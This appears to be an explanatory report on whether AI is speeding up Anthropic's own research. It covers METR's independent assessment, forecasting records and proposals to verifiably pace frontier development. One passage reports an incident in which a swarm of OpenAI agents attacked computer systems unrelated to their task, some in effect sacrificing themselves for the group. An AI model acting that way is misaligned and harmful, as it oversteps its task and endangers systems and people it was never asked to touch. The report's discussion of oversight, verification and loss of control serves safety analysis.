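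The investor Ramez Naam thinks METR's chart gives a badly misleading picture of such work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimated that the time horizon on real work, at an 80% success rate, was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

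Some of this gap arises because METR times contractors who are new to each project. An employee who knows the code can do the same task much faster, so the task would count as shorter. METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire and says they are "cleaner" than most real jobs. But Naam also found that the gap had roughly tripled since June. If he is right, the chart overstates both how good AI is at real work and how fast it is improving, which would count against the prediction.

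Productivity gains are hard to measure. METR found that newer models speed up programmers, but its trials no longer reliably measure by how much. Across the whole economy, Benjamin Todd saw no large effects on GDP or employment by October. This doesn't refute Anthropic's prediction, which was about progress in AI, not in the economy. But it does mean that this progress has so far affected people outside the labs much less than a reader might expect from the word "dramatic".

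### Who had been right?

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting political events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts were closer, but still too cautious. The table gives some of Todd's examples, including two of his own forecasts.

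| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
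| A famous unsolved mathematics problem | about 2054 (median AI researcher) | apparently solved in September 2026 |

Forecasters did much better over shorter periods. In Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts for 2025 with the results, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%. Most of the other median forecasts were fairly close too. Compounding may explain part of the difference. Someone who expects a seven-month doubling time when the true one is four months will be wrong by a factor of about 1.3 after four months and about six after two years.

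Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, but only slightly. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. This counts in Anthropic's favour, since people with a financial interest in exciting forecasts were more accurate than most neutral forecasters. But most of Todd's examples are benchmarks, where AI has improved fastest. Most forecasters, including Todd, were also right to expect little change in the wider economy by now.

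### What can people judge before March 2028?

Ethan Mollick, a business professor who tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release, concluded in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that it was "almost" artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Anthropic's definition of powerful AI is stricter because it refers to leading experts. By Mollick's account, Clark's forecast of powerful AI had not yet come true in November, with a few months left before its deadline. If Todd's rule of thumb applies, what Clark expected to happen nine months after the launch would happen between December 2026 and June 2028.

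Clark's forecast about self-improving AI now looks cautious beside some others. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, a company will in 2027 have AI systems that do research so well that it would rather keep them than the best human team. One of them had previously given this an even chance of happening before 2029. They shortened their forecasts after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Such a large change after a single report shows how uncertain these dates are.

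METR can keep checking whether the time horizon doubles every four months, but the checking will get harder if the horizon grows that fast. Timing three people on a single 768-hour task would take more than a year of skilled work in total. METR will probably have to base a growing share of the trend on guesses about how long people would need.

The prediction as a whole is hard to judge mainly because of its wording. By March 2028, AI could be finishing months of programming work on its own but still choosing poor research projects, and people could reasonably disagree about whether Anthropic had been right. The company could largely prevent that disagreement by naming a measure and a threshold now, before anyone knows the result.

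## Is AI speeding up Anthropic's own development of AI?

AI is almost certainly speeding up Anthropic's work, but it is unclear by how much. Claude writes most of the company's code, and METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The size of the speedup matters for the prediction made at the launch, which assumed that improvements in AI compound.

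### Doing a task and choosing it

The extreme form of this help would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its own successor alone. In *When AI builds itself*, their June 2026 report for the Institute, Favaro and Clark wrote that Anthropic had not reached that point and that reaching it was "not inevitable". If it happens, they expect computing power to determine how fast AI progresses. They also worry that the rare faults in today's models could become more common as models build their successors, until people lose control. Partly for this reason, they argue for having the option to pause AI development.

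AI can speed up research long before it can do all of the work. Suppose a lab takes 12 months to build a model, and each new model makes the lab's work 25% faster. The next model takes 9.6 months and the one after that less than eight. But research often gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each model also requires 25% more work than the last, the lab still needs 12 months every time. So evidence that AI helps Anthropic's staff doesn't by itself show that the company's models are improving faster.

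Favaro and Clark distinguish between doing a task and deciding which task is worth doing. A new engineer might be asked to repair a broken export button, a more experienced one to find out why a network slows down under heavy load, and a senior one to decide what the team should build next quarter. By mid-2026, Claude could handle problems like the slow network if a person supplied the goal. It was still much worse than people at choosing goals, which a system would have to do well to build its successor alone.

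### How much code does Claude write?

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure may be slightly too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and some of the remaining code comes from other software, not people.

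This share doesn't show how much faster the work goes. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a day and now has Claude write them has gone from 0% to 100% AI-written code without producing any more. The report's output figures are more useful, and show that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The report's introduction compares output with the years 2021 to 2025 to get this figure, but a later passage compares it with 2024. The two baselines differ because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and then rose. By the last quarter of 2025 it was 2.5 times the 2024 level, according to METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026). If output in 2025 averaged 1.75 times the 2024 level, the five-year average would be 1.15 times that level, and eight times the average would be about nine times the output of 2024. Kwa uses 2021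 to 2024 as the baseline, which fits the later passage.

Favaro and Clark acknowledge that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers added somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. People also have AI write code they would never have bothered to write themselves. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic didn't save four years of work, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to do it.

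Kwa estimated how much eight times as much code would increase a researcher's useful output. A standard economic formula raises the increase in code to the power of the share of time that researchers used to spend coding. If that share was half and AI helped with nothing else, useful output would be about 2.8 times as high, the square root of eight. If AI code is also 1.8 times as wordy as human code, and AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to around two. Kwa settled on about 2.5 but noted that others at METR disagreed.

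### What employees think

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

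People often misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In the METR trial, Kwa writes, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Some of that was due to inexperience with AI, which is not a problem at Anthropic. But METR (2026) also judged that an earlier staff survey, which Anthropic had used in its February risk report, provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

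*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, explains that a true fourfold gain could mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. Redwood Research considered a gain this large very unlikely.

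### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic gives every new model the same test, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

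If the original code took 52 minutes to run, Opus 4 would have cut that to about 17 minutes and Mythos Preview to one minute. But Anthropic can't train its real models 52 times faster. How much a model can speed up code depends on how inefficient the code is to begin with, and engineers have presumably already removed much of the waste from the code for Anthropic's largest models. Favaro and Clark advise readers to compare models with one another and with the human result, rather than rely on the size of the speedup. Those comparisons show that models have improved greatly at this kind of work, where software can check every attempt.

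To measure performance on everyday work, Anthropic had a separate Claude judge whether Claude Code completed employees' tasks without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. The success rate can include tasks with errors that neither the employee nor the judge noticed, and it can also change from month to month with the mix of tasks.

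Favaro and Clark think Claude's code has caught up with human code in quality too. Many employees considered it worse in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to the codebase. When the company ran this reviewer on past changes, it caught about a third of the bugs that had later caused incidents on claude.ai.

In the most ambitious test, Anthropic asked a group of Claude agents to carry out a whole research project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People may face the same problem when they oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. The score measures how much of the gap a method closes between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If these were 60% and 80%, for example, a method that reached 70% would close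 half the gap.

Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, so the agents had a number to improve. Their solution also did not work as well on full-scale models.

### Can Claude choose the next step?

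In Favaro and Clark's next-step test, Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice at 64% of 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. The moments came from real Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026 on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly. The models being tested saw only the work up to that moment, while the Claude judge could see how the session had ended.

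These results don't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. The researcher had made a poor choice at every one of these moments, so a sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. Similarly, a weaker chess player asked to replace only a stronger player's losing moves would often suggest something better, but might still lose most games against that player.

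At the 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Favaro and Clark ran this second test to check that the judge did not simply favour other Claudes, and the low rate suggests it did not. It also shows how much the 64% depends on which moments they selected. If researchers go wrong at one moment in ten and choose well at the rest, these rates imply that the model's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time. The model would win half of all comparisons only if researchers went wrong at about two moments in three. This calculation is rough because real sessions also contain many choices that are neither clearly good nor clearly bad.

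The rise from Opus 4.5's 51% is better evidence than the 64% itself, because the selection favoured both models equally. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions. The judge knew how the researcher's choice had turned out and had to guess how the model's would have turned out, so a plausible idea that would have failed could still win.

A model with this record could give a stuck researcher a useful second opinion, but it would be a poor replacement for the researcher, who doesn't know in advance which choices will turn out to be detours.

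### The parts that don't speed up

Favaro and Clark use Amdahl's law to explain why faster coding doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. Under this law from computing, the parts of a process that stay slow limit the speed of the whole. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

If half of a 40-hour project is coding and coding becomes eight times faster, the coding takes 2.5 hours instead of 20. The other work still takes 20 hours, so the project takes 22.5 hours and the engineer is about 1.8 times faster overall. Even if coding took no time, the engineer would be only twice as fast.

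Kwa's estimate of 2.8 is higher because Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of code and other work. With a fixed mix, the other work would have limited how many projects people finished, so total code could only have doubled. But it rose eightfold, so Anthropic's staff must be using much more code per project than before. This code is valuable if it runs experiments that answer questions people used to argue about, but it adds little if it mostly produces charts and tools that nobody needs. Anthropic has internal data that could help settle this.

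The company has already run into such limits. As engineers produced more code, human review became a bottleneck, which is one reason Anthropic has Claude review code too. Employees also come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Favaro and Clark apply the same law outside AI labs, where more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner.

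An obvious objection to the report is that people still do the most important work, which is choosing what to study. Favaro and Clark reply that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. They also argue that even if Claude never develops good judgement, each researcher can direct far more work than before.

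That is plausible, but directing more work means making more choices. A researcher who runs ten times as many experiments has to choose them all or leave some to Claude, whose choices are usually worse in cases where the researcher would have chosen well. Anthropic's study of its own staff found a similar limit, with agents spending about 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person.

Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes two sceptics. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, thought the increase in AI-written code showed that the technology was helpful, but not that it had made "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement. The magazine noted that the report appeared days after Anthropic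 confidentially filed to go public, and that Anthropic did not respond to questions about whether it had exaggerated.

Giansiracusa was right about the code figures, which show how much Anthropic uses AI but not how fast its models are improving. The share sale gave the company a reason to make its technology sound powerful, though a warning that people might lose control of it could also put investors off. Anthropic could best answer both critics with a measure of how fast its models are improving, checked by someone outside the company.

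### The September measurements

In September 2026, the Institute proposed three measurements that any frontier lab could publish regularly, and gave a snapshot of Anthropic's numbers. Anthropic wanted to show the public how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers. Claude's share of the code is much higher, which would make sense if Claude is better at carrying out tasks than at choosing them. A person may lead a project even when Claude writes all of its code. The 26% figure depends heavily on what Anthropic counts as leading, so changes over time will probably be more informative than the level.

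According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be doing nearly all of it by the end of that year. His projection assumes that the remaining research is no harder to automate than what Claude already leads, but the next-step test suggests that some of it is harder.

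The oversight measure covers people's ability to monitor and stop what agents do on Anthropic's systems. It matters more as Claude leads more work, because an agent that runs experiments overnight can make many mistakes before anyone looks. Figures for computing power would help outsiders tell whether a lab was slowing down. A company could promise to slow its research while using more chips to train new models, and a measure of AI's share of the work wouldn't show that.

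Anthropic expects all three numbers to change if labs agree to slow frontier development. They measure how a lab builds its models, unlike benchmarks, which test what the finished models can do. The numbers would be most useful if several labs published them using the same definitions.

### How METR estimated the pace

METR had much better access than other outsiders. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data covered benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and use of AI. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Claude for the work. Brinsa adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR saw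 test results for unreleased models but didn't ask to try the models itself.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It matched each model's score with the date when most Anthropic employees could start using the model, which let it include models that Anthropic had never released. It then compared the trend from March 2024 to October 2025 with the trend since.

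Scores rose about 1.9 times as fast in the later period. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post that redraws the data, gives the later pace on METR's graph as around 29 points a year. The earlier pace would then have been about 15 points a year, so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses, such as those assuming a different spread of task difficulty, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR considered most of them about equally good fits to the data. A result of 1.1 would mean Anthropic had hardly sped up, and 2.9 would mean it was making almost three years' progress in one.

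When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores may reflect real ability better. METR couldn't rule out either explanation.

It is also hard to tell a faster trend from a single jump. Mythos Preview scored much higher than earlier models, and the results from released models alone could reflect one big advance followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace. The unreleased models make this less likely, because they continue the steeper trend. The post by dprkay suggests that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend about 1.6 times as steep as before also fits well. A jump would be little help in predicting progress over the coming year,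 but a steeper trend may continue.

Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The team was not unanimous, and METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement does not cover work without clear answers, where the extent of the gains is unclear.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

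A lab can speed up for reasons other than AI, such as hiring better researchers, buying more chips or having a good idea. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but that with AI they now try far more ideas.

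METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark progress by October 2026, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution. AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact parts of model training on their own.

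If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the company would be working at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would then be making it about 1.7 times as fast. Kwa's estimate implies a similar speedup. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a company's speedup is a little over half of its researchers' productivity gain on a logarithmic scale, because research also needs computing power. By that rule, researchers who are 2.5 times as productive make the whole company about 1.7 times as fast. The agreement is partly luck, since both estimates are very uncertain and apply to different months.

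The various multiples measure different things, and confusing them makes AI's effect look much larger.

| Source | What it measures | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code records, second quarter of 2026 | code merged per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, March 2026 | researchers' estimates of their own output, compared with having no AI | 4 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | a researcher's useful output, counting only help from coding agents | about 2.5 |
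| Slack polls at Anthropic, October 2026 | employees' estimates of their own speed | about 12 |
| METR, October 2026 | how fast Anthropic's models improve, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 |

In the Slack polls, employees voted with emoji. Brinsa gives 12 as an average, while EconoTimes describes it as the upper end of the estimates. METR gave the polls little weight because people had not thought much about their answers. Even an accurate answer would not show how fast the models improve, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for it to run.

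METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop development from accelerating further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). One could still appear, since bottlenecks are often hard to see until work reaches them, as Anthropic learned with code review. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't judge how thoroughly METR searched for them.

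### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could disclose any such removal. METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

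Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. The concern is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a lab doubled its pace would be valuable to competitors and could make the race faster. Anthropic had explained the arrangement two weeks before METR finished, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it couldn't publicly share commercially sensitive details about computing and training, but would let evaluators see them and publish their reasoned conclusions.

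METR wrote that readers still have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The missing evidence might not settle the question even if everyone could see it, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. But outside experts can't offer their own interpretations without seeing it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was "hard to say exactly how much".

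METR's access made it possible to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In April the company said it was "well short of" a lasting doubling of its progress due to AI. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic's August risk report still put the speed-up below a factor of two, but with less confidence, because the company's most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models. According to Brinsa, the private version of the August report gave a central estimate just below two and said it "seems plausible" that the true figure was higher. Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

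The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, giving her own reading of the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

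Even some people who follow the subject closely had expected a smaller speedup. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many others were surprised by the speedup. Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that on 12 September Dario Amodei publicly urged the industry to slow down, while METR was still inside Anthropic measuring how much its AI development had sped up.

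## Why does the Institute want the world to be able to slow AI development?

The Institute's leaders fear that AI could soon improve faster than people learn to control it, and they don't think one company can prevent this by slowing down alone. Favaro and Clark made this case at the end of their June 2026 report, after showing how much Claude had sped up Anthropic's own work. They wanted labs and governments to be able to slow down together, though they did not ask anyone to stop. A joint slowdown would require ways for labs and governments to check on one another that don't exist yet.

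### The argument of June 2026

Favaro and Clark begin by claiming that more time would let safety research and public institutions catch up with the technology. Anthropic therefore wrote in the report that an effective slowdown "would likely be a good thing". Campaigners had called for a pause in 2023, but Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that it would have achieved little then, because the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models about what can go wrong, and Amodei thought that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

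A lab that stopped alone would gain little of this time. Favaro and Clark wrote that it could stop immediately, but that this would mainly change which company was in front. If the least careful developers caught up as a result, everyone might be less safe. According to Amodei, American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so if the leader stopped, the next lab would probably catch up within a few months.

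Favaro and Clark concluded that several well-resourced labs, in several countries, would have to stop under the same conditions, and that each would need to verify that the others had stopped. Without verification, a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. In an interview NPR broadcast in September, Clark called slowing AI a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi (2026), in *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). In such problems, everyone would be better off cooperating, but each participant has a reason not to. Verification solves the problem if every lab would rather slow down together than race, because no lab then has to fear being the only one that stops. If a lab would rather race whatever its rivals do, it would also take a penalty to make it stop, and Favaro and Clark didn't propose one.

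Anthropic wrote that if good verification existed, it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a forecast rather than a promise, and it doesn't specify which developers count as near the frontier. Amodei estimates that Chinese labs are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones. If that counts as near, the condition would be much harder to meet.

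Some headlines presented this as an immediate demand. Fortune's headline said Anthropic was urging "a global pause on development", although the article, Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026), explained that other labs would have to stop too. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026) more accurately described the proposal as a call for AI labs, including Anthropic, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin to build their successors.

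### Why it is hard to check

Favaro and Clark compared the task to arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a class of missiles and let each other's inspectors visit their bases and count what was there. Training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the June report, and their inputs have many other uses. A data centre training a forbidden model may contain the same chips as one running existing models for customers. Favaro and Clark thought that even catching some violations, a lower standard than confirming that everyone has complied, would be much harder with AI than with other technologies.

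Chips are an obvious thing to monitor because large training runs need a lot of them and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Goldstein (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that nobody could enforce a pause without monitoring the chip supply chain.

But a frontier model may need less computing than people assume. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and often far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A limit of 10^26 operations would have missed most of that year's Claude models. By a rough calculation, 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many operations in about three months. As training becomes more efficient,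 anyone breaking a limit needs fewer chips and becomes harder to find.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that rivals who don't trust each other could use to check each other's AI computing. Devices called network taps would record the data that passes through a data centre's network, and the operator would commit to those records so that it couldn't change them later. Inspectors would then pick some of the records at random and rerun the computations on isolated machines. This could show whether the chips were training a model or only running one, without repeating all the work.

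An agreement also has to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. If the trigger is vague, each lab can conclude that its own model hasn't reached it, and a lab that can't see how a pause would end has little reason to enter one. *Coordinated pausing*, an earlier proposal by Alaga and Schuett, used tests for dangerous capabilities as the trigger. When a model failed, the developer would pause some of its work, and other developers would pause related work once they heard. They would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

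### Proving which model is running

The Frontier Red Team has worked on one part of the verification problem. In Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), the team and outside cryptographers described a way to prove which model produced an answer. They suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing rules.

The company first commits to a model by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, much like the hashes that Anthropic publishes for software flaws. When the model answers a request, the company's computers also produce a short mathematical proof that the answer came from those weights. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights. If the company substituted another model, it could not produce a valid proof.

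Anthropic tested its system, FlashProve, on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. 智东西's *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* (2026) reports that the proof for one request was about 19 megabytes and took about 17 seconds to check. An earlier system, VerInf, took 17.7 hours to check a proof for the same model, although the hardware and tasks were different.

Checking a proof takes little computing, but producing one takes 70 to 95 times as much as producing the answer itself, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Random sampling could make proofs practical. If inspectors demanded them for one answer in a thousand, a lab would need only 7 to 10% more computing. Sampling could still detect cheating. If a forbidden model had produced 1% of the lab's answers, a random sample of 300 would include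 at least one of them about 95% of the time.

Suppose an agreement banned labs from using a new model for AI research during its first two months. A lab could prove that its researchers' coding agents were still running on the older model. But it could run the new model on other chips and leave those answers out of its records, so inspectors would still need something like network taps to know what all the chips were doing. FlashProve also doesn't cover training and works only if the lab cooperates.

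Labs have other reasons to develop such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, notes that the proofs would help a company detect tampering by its own staff. They would also let an auditor confirm that a model in use is the one that evaluators tested. These benefits don't depend on an international agreement, so labs may develop the technology even if governments never sign one.

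### The letter and Amodei's proposals

In June, Clark told Axios that Anthropic had always found it best to "give people a sense of what's coming". He wanted lawmakers to understand recursive self-improvement before they heard about it elsewhere, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*.

Employees at other AI companies soon supported the idea of building tools for a slowdown. On 28 July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures that day, and the letter's website later listed 1,171. As in June, a headline overstated the request. ABC11's *Employees at the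 world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported a call to slow AI, but the employees had asked for the ability to slow it.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, giving two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. Second, he was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, with some agents in effect sacrificing themselves for the group. The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

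He proposed three steps. First, every frontier lab would host embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need government help because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably under competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

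At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

- risk assessments, required when a lab starts training a model or using it internally, as well as at release
- testing by government or licensed outside bodies, with the power to block a release or internal training
- embedded evaluators in every frontier lab
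- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to build later ones
- capability thresholds that a model may not cross without matching progress in safety and security

The waiting period would initially last 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend it. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) described the difference as a sign of the pressure that competition and investors put on labs. Amodei called the shorter period an experiment and said it might get longer.

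Researchers can still use the previous model during the waiting period, so development slows but doesn't stop. If a new model would make research 25% faster, waiting 14 days to use it sets the lab back by only about three days, and waiting 90 days sets it back by 18. The better new models become at AI research, the more a waiting period slows development, so it is most useful for slowing recursive self-improvement.

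Anthropic's other voluntary steps required bigger sacrifices. It delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It also began moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety and security, according to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

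Amodei's position is narrower than the one Favaro and Clark took in June. They wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, and expected Anthropic to join one under the right conditions. Amodei rejected stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits and that labs can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed this could be done safely.

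### What should a limit measure?

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Labs would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that this showed competitors how OpenAI was doing, but that Pachocki thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

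A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69. Pachocki expected AI to gain further transformative abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7.

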